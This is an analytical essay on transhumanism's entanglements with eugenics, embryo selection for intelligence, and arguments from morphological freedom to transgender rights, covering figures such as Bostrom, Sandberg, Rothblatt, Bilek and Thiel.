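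The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words", according to a Guardian report that appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. The chair of Oxford's philosophy faculty board told students that she was "appalled and upset", according to the encyclopedia entry *Nick Bostrom*. Oxford opened an investigation, and on 10 August 2023 it told Bostrom "we do not consider you to be a racist" and accepted his apology as sincere. Those words come from an extract that Bostrom added to his apology, which has a gap in the middle and doesn't include Oxford's reasoning. Oxford closed his institute in April 2024, but the faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020, well before the email resurfaced.

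The claim about race was Bostrom's own, and no transhumanist principle depends on it. A person can want longer lives and better memories for everyone without holding any opinion on group differences. The message is still some evidence about the list's members, because Bostrom expected many of them to appreciate a statement for being repugnant, though his prompt apology suggests that at least some did not.

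Bostrom's published work is better evidence about the ideas than his email. Vice's *Prominent AI philosopher and father of longtermism sent very racist email* notes that critics had already called his concern over "dysgenic pressures" eugenicist. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, Bostrom listed the possibility that intellectually talented people would have too few children to sustain an advanced civilisation. He thought this would happen too slowly to matter, since genetic engineering would arrive first. He doesn't mention race in the passage, and the charge of racism rests on the email. But he treats the heredity of a population as something to worry about, as Julian Huxley did, which gives some support to the charge of eugenic thinking.

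### The neo-Nazi site and the web ring

Bostrom's message attracted little notice outside the list for about 25 years. But in 2000, transhumanists had to decide what to do about an avowed racist who claimed to be one of them.

Hughes discovered neo-Nazi propaganda on a site in a transhumanist web ring, a set of sites on one subject linked in a loop, and he told the other members. The site's owner, who called himself Marcus Eugenicus, described it as transhumanist and decorated it with pictures of space travel and heroic transcendence. He quoted Hitler and the founder of the American Nazi Party, and he wanted a racial eugenics that would combine selective breeding with genetic engineering.

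On another site Eugenicus set out a creed called "Prometheism". Its followers would seek a homeland and turn themselves into a new and superior species. The state could use force to improve their heredity. He thought it wasteful to cure a disease if a nation could breed it out. He rejected racial purity as a goal, since the new species would keep changing, but still linked intelligence to race. Followers would owe the eugenic state more loyalty than they owed their religion or the country they lived in.

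Eugenicus shared other transhumanists' wish to go beyond the human species but disagreed with them about who should decide. The Extropians rejected coercion even for the good of the whole, and the Transhumanist Declaration gives the right to use enhancement to "those who so wish". His views were internally consistent, but he could not have accepted either the Extropians' position or the Declaration.

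The ring's members argued over whether a neo-Nazi could be a transhumanist and whether to expel the site. By Hughes's account, some enjoyed the attacks on political correctness, though most abhorred the Nazism. Those who favored expulsion said transhumanism had humanist and liberal roots, and that an association with Nazis would be a public relations disaster. Others thought anyone who called themselves a transhumanist had a right to be heard.

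The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ already called racism unacceptable. It gave the specifically transhumanist reason that people should start learning now to care about minds unlike their own, because humanity may one day branch into several kinds of being. This is a good argument for anyone who hopes those beings will live together, but it would not have persuaded Eugenicus, who expected them to fight and wanted his own side to win.

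The ring's owner refused to remove the site and closed the ring instead. A new ring called Extrotech, which banned racist sites, replaced it and had seventeen members by the time Hughes wrote. Eugenicus started his own ring and took some of the old members with him.

Hughes is the main source for this, and he wanted to show that transhumanism needed firmer democratic commitments. But Yudkowsky, his sharpest critic on the matter, confirms the outline. In January 2002 he urged Hughes to remove the phrase "neo-Nazi" from his paper's abstract, because readers would imagine an organised movement where there had been only "a lone idiot who tried to join a webring". He did not dispute that the site existed or that the ring had shut down. He was right about the abstract, which listed "neo-Nazi" transhumanism beside the democratic kind as if they were comparable. Besides Eugenicus and his associates,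 Hughes names only Lyle Burkhead, who wrote in 1999 that the Third Reich was "the only model we have of a Transhumanist state" and apparently did nothing more about it.

But Yudkowsky's version is too favorable to the ring. By Hughes's account, the site had already joined, the owner would not expel it, and several members preferred the racist's new ring to the one that banned him. In a second message, Yudkowsky added that even a larger group of such people wouldn't be part of transhumanism, and that Eugenicus no more represented a branch of it than the spiritual writer Deepak Chopra represents a branch of quantum mechanics. The comparison is weak because physicists can show that Chopra misuses their equations, while a transhumanist is someone with certain hopes and values, at least some of which Eugenicus had. Max More conceded to the list that month that racist forms of transhumanism were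 possible.

In a resolution dated 25 February 2002, the association voted to declare all doctrines of racial or ethnic supremacy "incompatible with the fundamental tolerance and humanist roots of transhumanism" and to bar organisations that hold them from affiliating. A second resolution of the same date names Eugenicus and his group as unacceptable, along with UFO cults and the Raelians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity. The membership rule is clear, but the claim about humanist roots is shakier as history, because Huxley was both a humanist and a eugenicist. The episode is good evidence that the organised movement rejected racism when it had to choose. It needed a rule because the wish to surpass humanity does not by itself exclude people like Eugenicus.

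### How embryo selection works

The resolution rejected racial supremacy but took no position on parents who want a cleverer child. In 2002 that was mostly a matter for philosophers, but several companies now sell embryo selection for intelligence.

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and transfer one or more of the resulting embryos to the womb. Laboratories have long tested embryos for disorders caused by an extra chromosome or by a fault in a single gene. Sickle cell anaemia, for instance, comes from mutations in the HBB gene (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). Height, intelligence and the risk of heart disease depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people, then add them up for an individual to get a polygenic score.

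If parents choose the embryo with the highest score for a trait, the expected gain over an average embryo of theirs is

E(n) × σ × √(R²/2)

The number of embryos is n, and E(n) is how far above average, in standard deviations, the best of n random draws from a bell curve will typically fall. The symbol σ is the trait's standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, which is 15 points for IQ. R² is the share of the differences between people that the score accounts for. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that R² is divided by two because the parents are choosing among siblings, whose genetic variance is half that of the population. Taking the square root converts the variance back into points.

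Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, published a model in September 2026 whose score accounts for about 19% of the variation in intelligence. For ten embryos, E(n) is about 1.54, so the expected gain is 1.54 × 15 × √(0.19/2), or about 7.1 points. The company's figure is 7.2, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Nucleus also publishes a figure of 14.3 points, but that is the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten embryos, and parents choosing without the score would not deliberately pick the lowest.

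Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. With the same score, choosing the best of five would give about 5.4 IQ points, and the best of twenty about 8.6. Better knowledge of the genes involved would raise the gain more than adding embryos would. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten, assuming that scientists would identify far more of those genes. Bostrom's co-authorship of that paper ties embryo selection to transhumanism much more directly than the email does.

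All these figures are averages from a model, since nobody has followed children chosen this way to adulthood. Many patients don't produce ten usable embryos, and the one with the best score may fail to implant. Nucleus tested its predictions on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in a British database. Such scores are usually less accurate for people of other ancestries, and Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* warns that there is little guarantee they will work for those groups.

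An average gain is also a poor guide to how one child will turn out. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, as researchers commonly find, the child from the top-scoring embryo would have a higher IQ than a child from another of the ten about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, made a similar distinction on 11 September 2026 when it concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. It recommended that the company change or drop several advertising claims. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the ruling also covered claims about disease risk, height and eye colour, and that Nucleus will appeal.

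The case for screening against disease also depends on how parents use the scores. In *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) found through modelling that discarding only the embryos at very high risk achieves little, while choosing the one at lowest risk can reduce the relative risk substantially. But halving the risk of a disease that affects one person in a hundred spares only one child in two hundred. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine decided in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinics to offer, and that choosing embryos for intelligence or height lies outside reproductive medicine.

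### The companies and their backers

For some years, Genomic Prediction and Orchid, the companies that offered polygenic scores for embryos, scored them only for disease risk. The blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* says that predicting height or IQ would have been a trivial extension of their technology and that everybody expected someone to try it. Nucleus did so in June 2025, in partnership with Genomic Prediction.

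According to Michigan Public (2026), Orchid still reports only health risks. Herasight adds height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus also covers eye colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness. "We call it genetic optimization," says Kian Sadeghi, who founded Nucleus. The term overstates what the product does, since parents choose among embryos they already have and nobody improves any of them. The Information reports that Orchid charges $2,500 an embryo. *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies' Eye Color and IQ* (Small, 2026) gives that figure as the top price in the industry.

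Much of the money comes from well-known technology investors. Nucleus has raised $32 million, and the encyclopedia entry *Nucleus Genomics* lists Peter Thiel's firm Founders Fund among the company's investors. Orchid thanked Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anne Wojcicki of the genetic testing company 23andMe for its first $4.6 million. Live Science (2026) names Sam Altman and Elon Musk as customers of the industry. *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* (Fabo, 2026) notes an accusation, which Orchid denies, that the company helped Musk and other parents screen for intelligence.

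Other investors have gone beyond selection to heritable editing, in which scientists would alter an embryo's DNA and the child would pass the change on to any descendants. Fortune (2025) reports that Preventive had raised $30 million to work on embryo editing from backers including Armstrong and Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin. According to the same article, seventy countries ban the practice or block it through funding rules. Cathy Tie, who once held a fellowship from Thiel, runs a rival company in New York, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, writes that the company aims to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The company is still testing its technology on cells.

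Investing in Orchid is poor evidence that someone holds transhumanist views. People may back the company because they want fewer sick children or expect a profit, without wanting anyone to become posthuman. Critics of transhumanist ideas can instead cite prominent transhumanists who have publicly argued for embryo selection. In his 2023 apology, Bostrom favoured "wide parental choice", including for some enhancements that treat no disease.

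Morphological freedom cannot justify selecting embryos, since it covers only a person's own body. Transhumanists need a further principle, that parents may decide which of their possible children to have.

### Parental choice and state eugenics

Defenders of embryo selection say that it differs in kind from twentieth-century eugenics. The Information describes an Orchid customer who carries a BRCA1 mutation and lost his mother and aunt to ovarian cancer when he was young. He wanted to test his embryos so that his children would not inherit the risk. An official who sterilised a woman because a board thought her unfit took away her chance to have children, for the supposed good of the population. The Orchid customer is choosing freely for his own family, and no living person loses anything by it, though those who regard an embryo as a person will deny the last point. Parents will also want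 different things, so no central authority sets one standard.

Parental consent is a much stronger defence of embryo selection than of embryo editing. A child whose parents chose her embryo cannot easily complain that they should have picked another, because then she would not exist. But if an edit goes wrong, a child has to live with damage she might otherwise have escaped.

People also dispute whether the word "eugenics" applies. Bostrom poses himself the question of whether he supports eugenics and answers "No, not as the term is commonly understood", which the Guardian reported that fellow academics found evasive. The Center for Genetics and Society complains that some transhumanists avoid the label by defining eugenics as authoritarian. The complaint has force, because Huxley was a eugenicist even though he wanted sterilisation to be voluntary. But Bostrom's answer is less evasive than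 it sounds, because he goes on to say which practices he favours. A father who only wants to spare his children cancer is not a eugenicist by the usual definition, because he is not trying to improve a population.

Pronatalism, the view that falling birth rates are a danger and people should have more children, makes that line harder to draw. Genetic Literacy Project (2025), which reposts a news report on Orchid, says that Musk, Thiel and Vice President JD Vance have all repeatedly argued that low birth rates threaten industrialised nations. It also calls Thiel an early benefactor of Noor Siddiqui, Orchid's founder. Pronatalism in this form concerns only the number of children born, so a pronatalist can oppose embryo selection altogether. But it starts from the needs of a nation, and anyone who supports embryo selection because the nation needs cleverer children shares Huxley's aim, even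 if every parent chooses freely. The three men's worry about birth rates does not show that they hold this further view.

Parents who are legally free to refuse embryo selection may still find it hard to do so. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that companies such as Herasight press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. If a hundred children apply for ten places at a school that admits the cleverest, a family that buys its child seven extra IQ points gains an advantage. If all hundred families buy them, they have all paid for the same ten places, including parents who would rather have abstained but didn't want their child to fall behind. The argument applies to anything people value because it puts them ahead of others. It doesn't apply to health, because one child's healthy heart doesn't disadvantage another child. Extra intelligence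 is probably valuable partly for the competitive advantage and partly for its own sake. Private tutoring creates the same pressure, and few people call it eugenics or want to ban it, but it doesn't involve parents ranking their children before birth.

Unequal access is the more serious worry at present prices. Testing ten embryos at Orchid's rate costs $25,000 on top of the IVF. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others can't, and Live Science predicts that the industry will give people who are already ahead a further competitive advantage. A gain of seven points is about half a standard deviation, enough to matter if it is real and the rich buy it generation after generation. Even if the test were free, the scores would still work best for people of European ancestry, because researchers built them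 using Europeans' DNA.

Hughes, a social democratic transhumanist, proposed including genetic choice in public health insurance. That would make it more affordable, but the insurer would have to decide which traits deserve public money. Paying to test embryos for breast cancer risk but not for eye colour would be an ordinary medical judgement. If the insurer also paid for selection for intelligence, a public body would be promoting one idea of a better child across the population, and the policy would become harder to distinguish from state eugenics. Libertarian transhumanists would leave the choice to the market, which avoids this problem but keeps the inequality.

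Disability-rights advocates object to the very practice of selecting embryos to avoid disability. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that prenatal testing lets a single trait stand for the whole possible person. On this view, parents who reject an embryo because the child would be deaf have decided that deafness is all they need to know about that child. Others fear that as fewer people are born with a condition, those who have it will find fewer specialists and allies, and less patience from other people.

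Parents can reply that they are expressing a wish about their own child, not a judgment of anyone else's worth. A woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida does not insult people who have it. But folic acid protects whichever child she has, while selection replaces one possible child with another, and Asch's objection rests on that difference. The practical fear is that support will shrink as fewer people are born with a disability, and their numbers fall whatever parents intend. A society could keep paying for care and access, but individual parents cannot promise that it will.

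Asch's argument applies at least as strongly to the older tests for chromosomal and single-gene disorders, which identify embryos that would have a particular disability, as to polygenic scores like those from Nucleus, which shift the odds a little. Anyone who accepts the older tests but rejects the new ones therefore needs a different reason, such as the weakness of the predictions or the race for advantage. Agreeing with Asch means objecting to ordinary reproductive medicine too, and transhumanists are only the most enthusiastic of its supporters.

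## The argument from bodily freedom to transgender rights

Morphological freedom covers an adult who wants to change her own sex, but not a choice among embryos. Anders Sandberg used change of sex as an example in 2001, in what became transhumanists' standard defence of the right. Martine Rothblatt, a transgender entrepreneur, went further and argued that people who accept a change of sex should also accept the exchange of a human body for a computer. Some fierce opponents of transhumanism agree with Rothblatt that the two changes are linked, and oppose both for that reason.

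### Sandberg's derivation

In *Morphological Freedom*, a talk to a transhumanist conference in Berlin, Sandberg (2001) starts from the right to life, which he takes to mean that others must not stop a person from surviving. He adds a right to seek happiness, because there is little point in protecting a life that could never be happy.

From these two Sandberg derives a right to freedom. People must be able to act in their own interest to survive, and since they differ about what makes them happy, they need room to pursue happiness in different ways. He has to assume that if a person has a right to something, others may not block what she needs to get it. This is plausible only within limits, since a man who needs a kidney to survive may not take someone else's. Sandberg also has to assume that an adult's own judgement should prevail when others disagree about how she ought to live, which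 a paternalist would deny.

Sandberg next argues for a right to one's own body. If others can coerce or threaten a person's body, he says, that person has no choice but to obey, and their other rights become irrelevant. He needs only the premise that whoever controls a person's body controls the person, which slavery and imprisonment confirm.

The last step, from a right to one's body to a right to modify it, is the most contested. Sandberg gives the examples of dyeing his hair and changing sex, and argues that if he can't be happy without such a change, his freedom has to include a right to make it. He argues similarly that freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity, so forbidding changes to the brain also limits the states of mind people can reach.

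The unstated premise is that altering a body is just another way of using it. But a right to stop others from cutting me doesn't obviously include a right to have myself cut. John Locke, the usual authority for the idea that people own themselves, thought that they also belonged to God and had no right to destroy themselves. The sociologist Steve Fuller doubts that morphological freedom extends Locke's doctrine only slightly, as its proponents claim. He thinks transhumanists add a freedom to be whoever one wants to the older freedom to do whatever one wants. Sandberg's best answer is that people have always altered themselves, with tattoos, piercings and now plastic surgery. An opponent who accepts those has to explain why a change of sex is different.

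The right also protects people who don't want to change. Sandberg imagines a health official who realises that disabled people cost the public a great deal and that new treatments could cure them. Many would gladly accept, but others have built their lives and identities around the disability and would take a compulsory cure as an attack on their dignity. Sandberg wants a right that protects both groups. After he posted the talk to the Extropians' list that August, he told a reader that some self-described transhumanists had angered disabled people by not accepting their right to stay as they were.

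Sandberg thinks a ban on forced treatment would not be enough, because the official could still publicly condemn people who refused the cure as irresponsible. He therefore wants legal protection against discrimination for people with unusual bodies. This goes beyond his description of morphological freedom as a purely negative right, a right against interference, because it gives employers a new duty not to reject job applicants for their bodies. A strict libertarian could accept his derivation of morphological freedom and still reject that duty.

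In a later book chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg admits that the right alone does little to define its limits. He turns to the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, who distinguishes three foundations for such a right: human nature, people's interests and their autonomy. A right founded on interests would not cover a man who wanted to make himself permanently less intelligent, since that would nearly always be bad for him, while one founded on autonomy would not cover a change that destroyed the ability to choose. Sandberg treats gender reassignment as a change closely linked to a person's identity, and neither limit obviously excludes it.

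Some critics attack the right to morphological freedom as a whole. The New Atlantis describes it as an attempt to push modern liberalism to its "furthest logical extreme", a description Sandberg might well accept. Sloat, in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, objects that complete freedom to modify oneself could endanger future generations. That is a serious objection to altering genes that one's children would inherit, but hormones and surgery don't alter those genes.

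### Rothblatt and the freedom of form

Rothblatt, a lawyer by training, founded the satellite radio company Sirius, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics and the Terasem Movement. The Recovering Democracy Archives' notes to *Respecting Choice* (1995), her Houston speech on genital surgery, describe Terasem as a religion whose followers believe that technology will eventually make death optional.

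Martine Rothblatt's book *The Apartheid of Sex* (1995) compares labelling babies male or female with South Africa's old practice of stamping a race on identity papers. The historian Harold Brackman, who has known her since the 1970s, writes in *Martine Rothblatt's The Apartheid of Sex 15 Years Later* (2009) that she argues like a lawyer, with a fallback position. Her main claim is that human biology forms a continuum, with no absolute line between male and female. Readers who reject this can still accept her second claim, that the real differences are far too small to justify the inequality societies have built on them. Brackman calls her a libertarian "with a small 'l'" because she cares more about individual self-realisation than about perfecting government.

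Rothblatt extended the argument to machines in a new edition, part of which she posted online as *From Transgender to Transhuman* (2010). She thinks technology has already separated gender from anatomy. Machines removed most of the reasons for dividing work by sex, medicine let people change their bodies, and the internet let them live as whatever sex they liked. She concludes that a person's gender lies in the mind, not the genitals. She then argues that being human also lies in the mind, so a human being doesn't need flesh.

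She describes the technology in a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), edited by More and Vita-More. A computer would store a detailed record of a person's memories and habits, called a "mindfile", and software called "mindware" would use it to think and feel as that person does. Rothblatt believes the result would be the same person in a new form, much as transsexuals "choose a new form although they are still the same person". She therefore calls freedom of gender the "gateway to a freedom of form".

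Rothblatt says the law would create an "apartheid of form" if it treated people whose minds exist in software as mere machines. She wants legislators to change the definition of death so that someone whose mind continues in software is still legally alive, and to let minds that began as software become citizens as immigrants do. At least two psychologists would first have to agree that the applicant showed consciousness, reason and empathy. She compares this to the interviews psychologists hold before authorising genital surgery.

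The comparison between uploading and changing sex is weakest on the question of survival. A patient keeps the same living brain after surgery, so nobody needs a theory of mind to know that the patient has survived. Uploading preserves a person only if functionalism or something like it is true, and Rothblatt calls it "debatable" whether a software mind can be the same as one based in flesh. A reader can therefore agree with all her views on gender and still believe that the uploaded person has died.

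She also dismisses too quickly the fear that computer minds would outvote humans. She compares it to Afrikaners' arguments against ending apartheid and men's arguments against votes for women. But neither group of new voters could be copied, whereas a company might make a million loyal citizens before an election. Her later rule of "one mind, one vote" would stop one person from voting through several synchronised bodies, but it would still give a vote to each of a million copies that had begun to live separately.

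### The anarchist version

In *Anarchy and Transhumanism*, William Gillis (2020) wants people to expand their physical freedom "just as we seek to expand our social freedom". He thinks anarchists who reject the authority of the state should also reject the authority of gender and of how the body currently works. In his view, nobody should treat one kind of body as the normal "baseline", and each person should decide which of their traits are impairments and which are part of who they are.

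Sandberg treats morphological freedom as a negative right, but Gillis calls it a "positive freedom", meaning that people need the means to change themselves as well as permission. As an anarchist, he doesn't want a state to supply those means. He points to activists who run abortion clinics, distribute the overdose-reversal drug naloxone and print prosthetic limbs for children. So someone can take the positive view without supporting public health insurance, though volunteers may find it harder to provide surgery for everyone who wants it.

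Gillis claims that transgender issues have been "at the core of transhumanism from the start", but the record supports a more modest claim. In his talk, Sandberg mentioned changing sex in passing, next to dyeing one's hair, and noted with amusement that few in his audience remembered Dana International, the transsexual singer who had won the Eurovision Song Contest three years earlier. However, about 8% of respondents to the Extropians' 2002 polls described their gender as something other than male or female, so the subject was not foreign to the movement.

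He also says that many reactionaries left transhumanism for neoreaction when they recognised what it implied about gender, race and class, but he names none of them and gives no numbers. He calls transhumanism without anarchism "totally untenable", arguing that only an extremely authoritarian system could give people powerful tools and then control their use. That is an exaggeration, because a government can forbid people to brew dangerous viruses at home and still let them take whatever hormones they like.

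James Hughes made a milder claim in a 2006 article, writing that transhumanists have a "natural affinity" with supporters of gay rights and women's liberation because both groups put reason and liberty before taboo. Fuller similarly calls transhumanists natural allies of transgender activists. Such an affinity makes an alliance likely, but transhumanists can stay out of it without contradicting themselves.

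### Bilek's objection and the alleged plan

Jennifer Bilek, an American writer, accepts Rothblatt's link between changing sex and leaving the human body behind, and is horrified by it. In her July 2025 Spectator article, *The architects of 'AI rights' are a threat to humanity*, she argues that if children learn they can "mix and match parts of their anatomy", they will easily accept having AI added to their bodies. In her newsletter, she adds that transgender medicine leads towards technological reproduction, which would take childbearing away from women. She claims that changing sex prepares people to leave the human body behind and, separately, that powerful people are promoting it for that purpose.

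The claim about preparation has some basis, since Rothblatt does present transgender people as forerunners. She writes of "a queer line of development from transgender to transhuman" in a passage that Tittle reproduces in *PostGender*. If Bilek is right that a person's sex is essential to their humanity, then teaching people that they can change it weakens their attachment to being human. But she needs to defend that premise, because someone who thinks people are human for other reasons, such as their capacity for thought and affection, has no cause to share her alarm.

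As a prediction about attitudes, her claim needs evidence that people who accept transgender medicine become readier to accept brain implants, and she offers none. There is also reason to doubt it, since most people who take hormones want a particular kind of human body and would gain nothing from having no body at all. Bilek's phrase "body-denying ideology" fits Rothblatt's hopes for software much better than it fits a woman who undergoes painful surgery because her body matters to her. People have also lived with pacemakers and artificial hips for decades without becoming eager to merge with computers.

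Bilek bases her claim of a plan mainly on connections among rich people. Rothblatt worked on transgender law and advocates rights for AI. The Pritzker family invests in medical technology and, she says, promotes gender ideology in schools. Tim Gill, who made his money in software, is a leading funder of gay rights and now invests in home AI systems. In another newsletter post, *Martine Rothblatt*, Bilek calls Rothblatt a founding father of the "transgender" empire.

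These facts have simpler explanations. Gill is gay and has an obvious reason to support gay rights, and many software millionaires invest in AI. Rothblatt has spent decades publishing her aims under her own name. To show a plan, Bilek would need letters, minutes, grants or other evidence that these people had agreed to use transgender medicine to merge humanity with machines.

The dates don't support one of her examples of ambassadors pressing foreign governments to change their laws on legal gender. She notes that Gill's husband, Scott Miller, became the American ambassador to Switzerland in 2021 and that a Swiss law making it easier to change one's legal gender took effect on 1 January 2022. But the Swiss parliament had passed that law in December 2020, before the president who appointed Miller took office. Her other example, Hungary, refused to change its laws, as she acknowledges.

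The philosopher Aaron Rabinowitz had already criticised stories of this kind in February 2022. In *Fears of creeping transhumanism give space for overt conspiracism*, published in The Skeptic, he argued that conspiracy theories about transhumanism, many of which cast Jewish billionaires such as George Soros as the villains, had entered gender-critical and radical feminist circles in a cleaned-up form. He said that belonging to those circles does not make someone an antisemite or a conspiracy theorist, but he worried that talk of a funded "trans agenda" made members more receptive to far-right ideas.

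Rabinowitz, who says he sympathises with some forms of transhumanism, gives a good reason to be wary of any story about a few rich families secretly steering a civilisation. But a story's ancestry can't show that it is false, and the better reason to reject the alleged plan is that Bilek's evidence doesn't support it. Her philosophical objection doesn't depend on the alleged plan, and many people who have never heard of the Pritzkers share her unease about treating the body as raw material.

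### Four questions about transgender people

Sandberg describes rights of this kind as universal. A transhumanist who claims morphological freedom for himself therefore has to grant it to others. He is inconsistent if he also wants the law to stop competent adults from changing sex, unless he has a reason that he would apply just as strictly to the changes he wants to make. He may still dislike how other people use the right, as a defender of free speech may dislike a book.

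Public arguments about transgender people mix together adults' access to treatment, the treatment of minors, public funding for treatment, and recognition by other people and by law. The right to morphological freedom has clear implications only for adults' access, so anyone who accuses Peter Thiel or Elon Musk of betraying it needs to establish which issue he was discussing.

**Adults' access to treatment.** Sandberg's right includes letting other people modify one's body, so it rules out a law that forbids willing doctors to give hormones or surgery to informed adults. A transhumanist can still argue publicly that many patients will regret the treatment and that doctors should explain the risks fully. He can also defend a surgeon who refuses to operate, because a negative right obliges nobody to help.

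A transhumanist may also object that a treatment is unsafe, but then he must apply the same standard to other treatments. In his later chapter, Sandberg discusses Elizabeth Parrish, an American executive who says she had an experimental gene therapy abroad to build muscle and slow her ageing. Nobody knew whether it would work. A transhumanist who defends Parrish's freedom to take that risk cannot reasonably use uncertainty alone to justify a ban on hormones, which doctors have prescribed for decades.

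Sandberg treats mental illness as a special case, and an opponent might use that exception to exclude transgender adults. But the exception concerns people who can't make the decision, and a diagnosis alone doesn't show that someone can't. A man with depression can usually consent to a heart operation. The opponent would have to show that a particular patient couldn't understand or weigh the choice. He would also have to accept the same test for a depressed man who wants his body frozen after death.

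**Treatment of minors.** Sandberg's argument covers only "informed consenting adults", so a transhumanist can favour or oppose hormones for a fourteen-year-old without contradicting it. They might leave the decision to parents and doctors, allow treatment once a teenager understands the consequences, or forbid it until eighteen. Much depends on how the treatment affects young patients, which is a medical question that a theory of rights cannot answer.

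His other opinions may limit the positions he can consistently take. If he thinks parents should be free to edit an embryo's genes to make a child taller, he would let them make a permanent change that treats no disease to someone who has no say. If he also says that no parent may ever approve hormones for a sixteen-year-old who asks for them, he needs to explain why consent from both parent and child counts for less than consent from the parent alone. He might point to better evidence about the safety of one procedure.

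The right not to be modified is also a good reason to postpone irreversible procedures, including cosmetic operations on infants whose genitals are not typically male or female, until the patient can decide. It doesn't settle every case, because puberty also changes a body permanently. Transhumanists can't easily reply, as many people would, that puberty is natural, because they don't accept that defence of ageing.

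Sandberg says that if he wants green skin, that is his own problem, and others may not stop him but don't have to support him. A libertarian who opposes public funding for all medicine can therefore oppose it for transgender patients too. In the later chapter, Sandberg replies to critics who think this right is too weak. Gregor Wolbring argues that it may leave less able people behind, and Dale Carrico argues that nobody consents freely without reliable information and guarantees such as a basic income and universal health care. Sandberg regards this as the usual dispute between liberals and social democrats over resources, and both sides can invoke morphological freedom.

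Anyone who wants public insurance to cover enhancements, as Hughes does, would need to show a difference in cost, benefit or evidence to justify excluding a change of sex. Transgender patients also have a reason not to rely on morphological freedom alone when they ask for public money. If a change of sex is simply a choice about one's body, an insurer can treat it like a facelift. A claim to payment is stronger if it rests on medical need, and many patients make it on that basis.

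**Recognition by others and by law.** A right to alter one's body does not by itself oblige other people to describe the result in a particular way. Sandberg asks for "a large dose of tolerance", but a man who refuses to call a transgender colleague a woman hasn't interfered with her body, though he may be rude. Some people also want a new gender marker on their passport without having had any treatment, and they need an argument beyond the right to alter one's body.

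In *Freedom of Gender*, the philosopher Rach Cosker-Rowland (2025) argues from the right to live with integrity, which means that people can live by their own view of who they are and what makes life worthwhile. Liberals already use this right to explain religious freedom. Malaysia registers ethnic Malays as Muslim at birth, whatever they believe, and makes it very hard or impossible to change their registered religion. Cosker-Rowland thinks a state acts similarly when it fixes a person's legal gender at birth. Hungary did so in 2020. In 2023 and 2024, seven American states stopped letting people change the gender on their birth certificates and driving licences, and in early 2025 the federal government stopped issuing passports that match transgender people's gender identity.

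Cosker-Rowland also cites a 2015 survey in which 25% of transgender Americans reported verbal harassment after showing a document that didn't match their gender. Other philosophers, including Kathleen Stock and Holly Lawford-Smith, deny a right to change the gender markers on documents because they object to the consequences. A transhumanist can consistently agree with them by holding that adults are free to change their bodies but that the state should go on recording their sex at birth.

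He would, however, be defending a document that the state issues and often requires people to show, which ought to trouble a libertarian more than a private insult does. He would contradict morphological freedom if he wanted the marker in order to expose and punish people who had changed their bodies, since Sandberg's health official pressures disabled people who refuse a cure in the same way. Rothblatt's followers would find the marker even harder to defend, because they want the law to treat an uploaded mind as the same citizen, whatever its form. They can hardly insist that the body a woman had at birth should determine the marker on her passport for life.

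## Thiel, Musk and longevity advocates on transgender people

Peter Thiel wants to abolish death, Elon Musk wants to connect brains to computers, and Jim O'Neill, who became US deputy health secretary in 2025, used to run a foundation that looked for ways to reverse ageing. Whether any of them would deny transgender people a freedom he claims for himself depends on whether he was discussing adults' access to treatment, the treatment of minors, public funding or recognition. The same distinctions apply to Montana, which has tried to become a centre for experimental medicine while banning gender treatment for minors.

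### Thiel's interview with Ross Douthat

On 26 June 2025 the New York Times published an interview with Thiel by Ross Douthat, a conservative Catholic columnist. Douthat said that many people in AI hoped for a successor species or a merger of mind and machine, and asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) reproduces the exchange. Thiel said "Uh", then that he didn't know, then that the question contained many implicit questions. When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel answered "Yes", and added that he would also like "us to radically solve these problems".

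Heer concludes that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are "sick of the human species", which is a lot to infer from a pause followed by a yes. Douthat's question is also harder for a transhumanist than it sounds. If everyone alive and their children took treatments that stopped ageing and rebuilt the brain, the population would not have died out, but by Max More's criteria it would soon consist only of posthumans. Someone who hoped for this could reasonably ask what Douthat meant by "endure". Thiel didn't give that explanation, though, and it isn't clear from the transcript why he hesitated.

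He then described the transhumanist ideal as turning the natural body into an immortal one. He referred in fairly crude terms to people who cross-dress or have genital surgery, and said "we want more transformation than that". He said the criticism was not that these changes were "weird and unnatural" but that they were "pathetically little". He wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

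Readers with very different politics understood this the same way. The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of transhumanism, takes Thiel to mean that changing sex doesn't go far enough, and quotes the passage at length in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025). Wetherill (2026) agrees with this reading in *Gay billionaire wants tech-made transhumans amid killer AI warning*, an article for the LGBT news site PinkNews. The Colson Center, a conservative Christian organisation that calls transhumanism a heresy, reads him as complaining that transition changes bodies too little.

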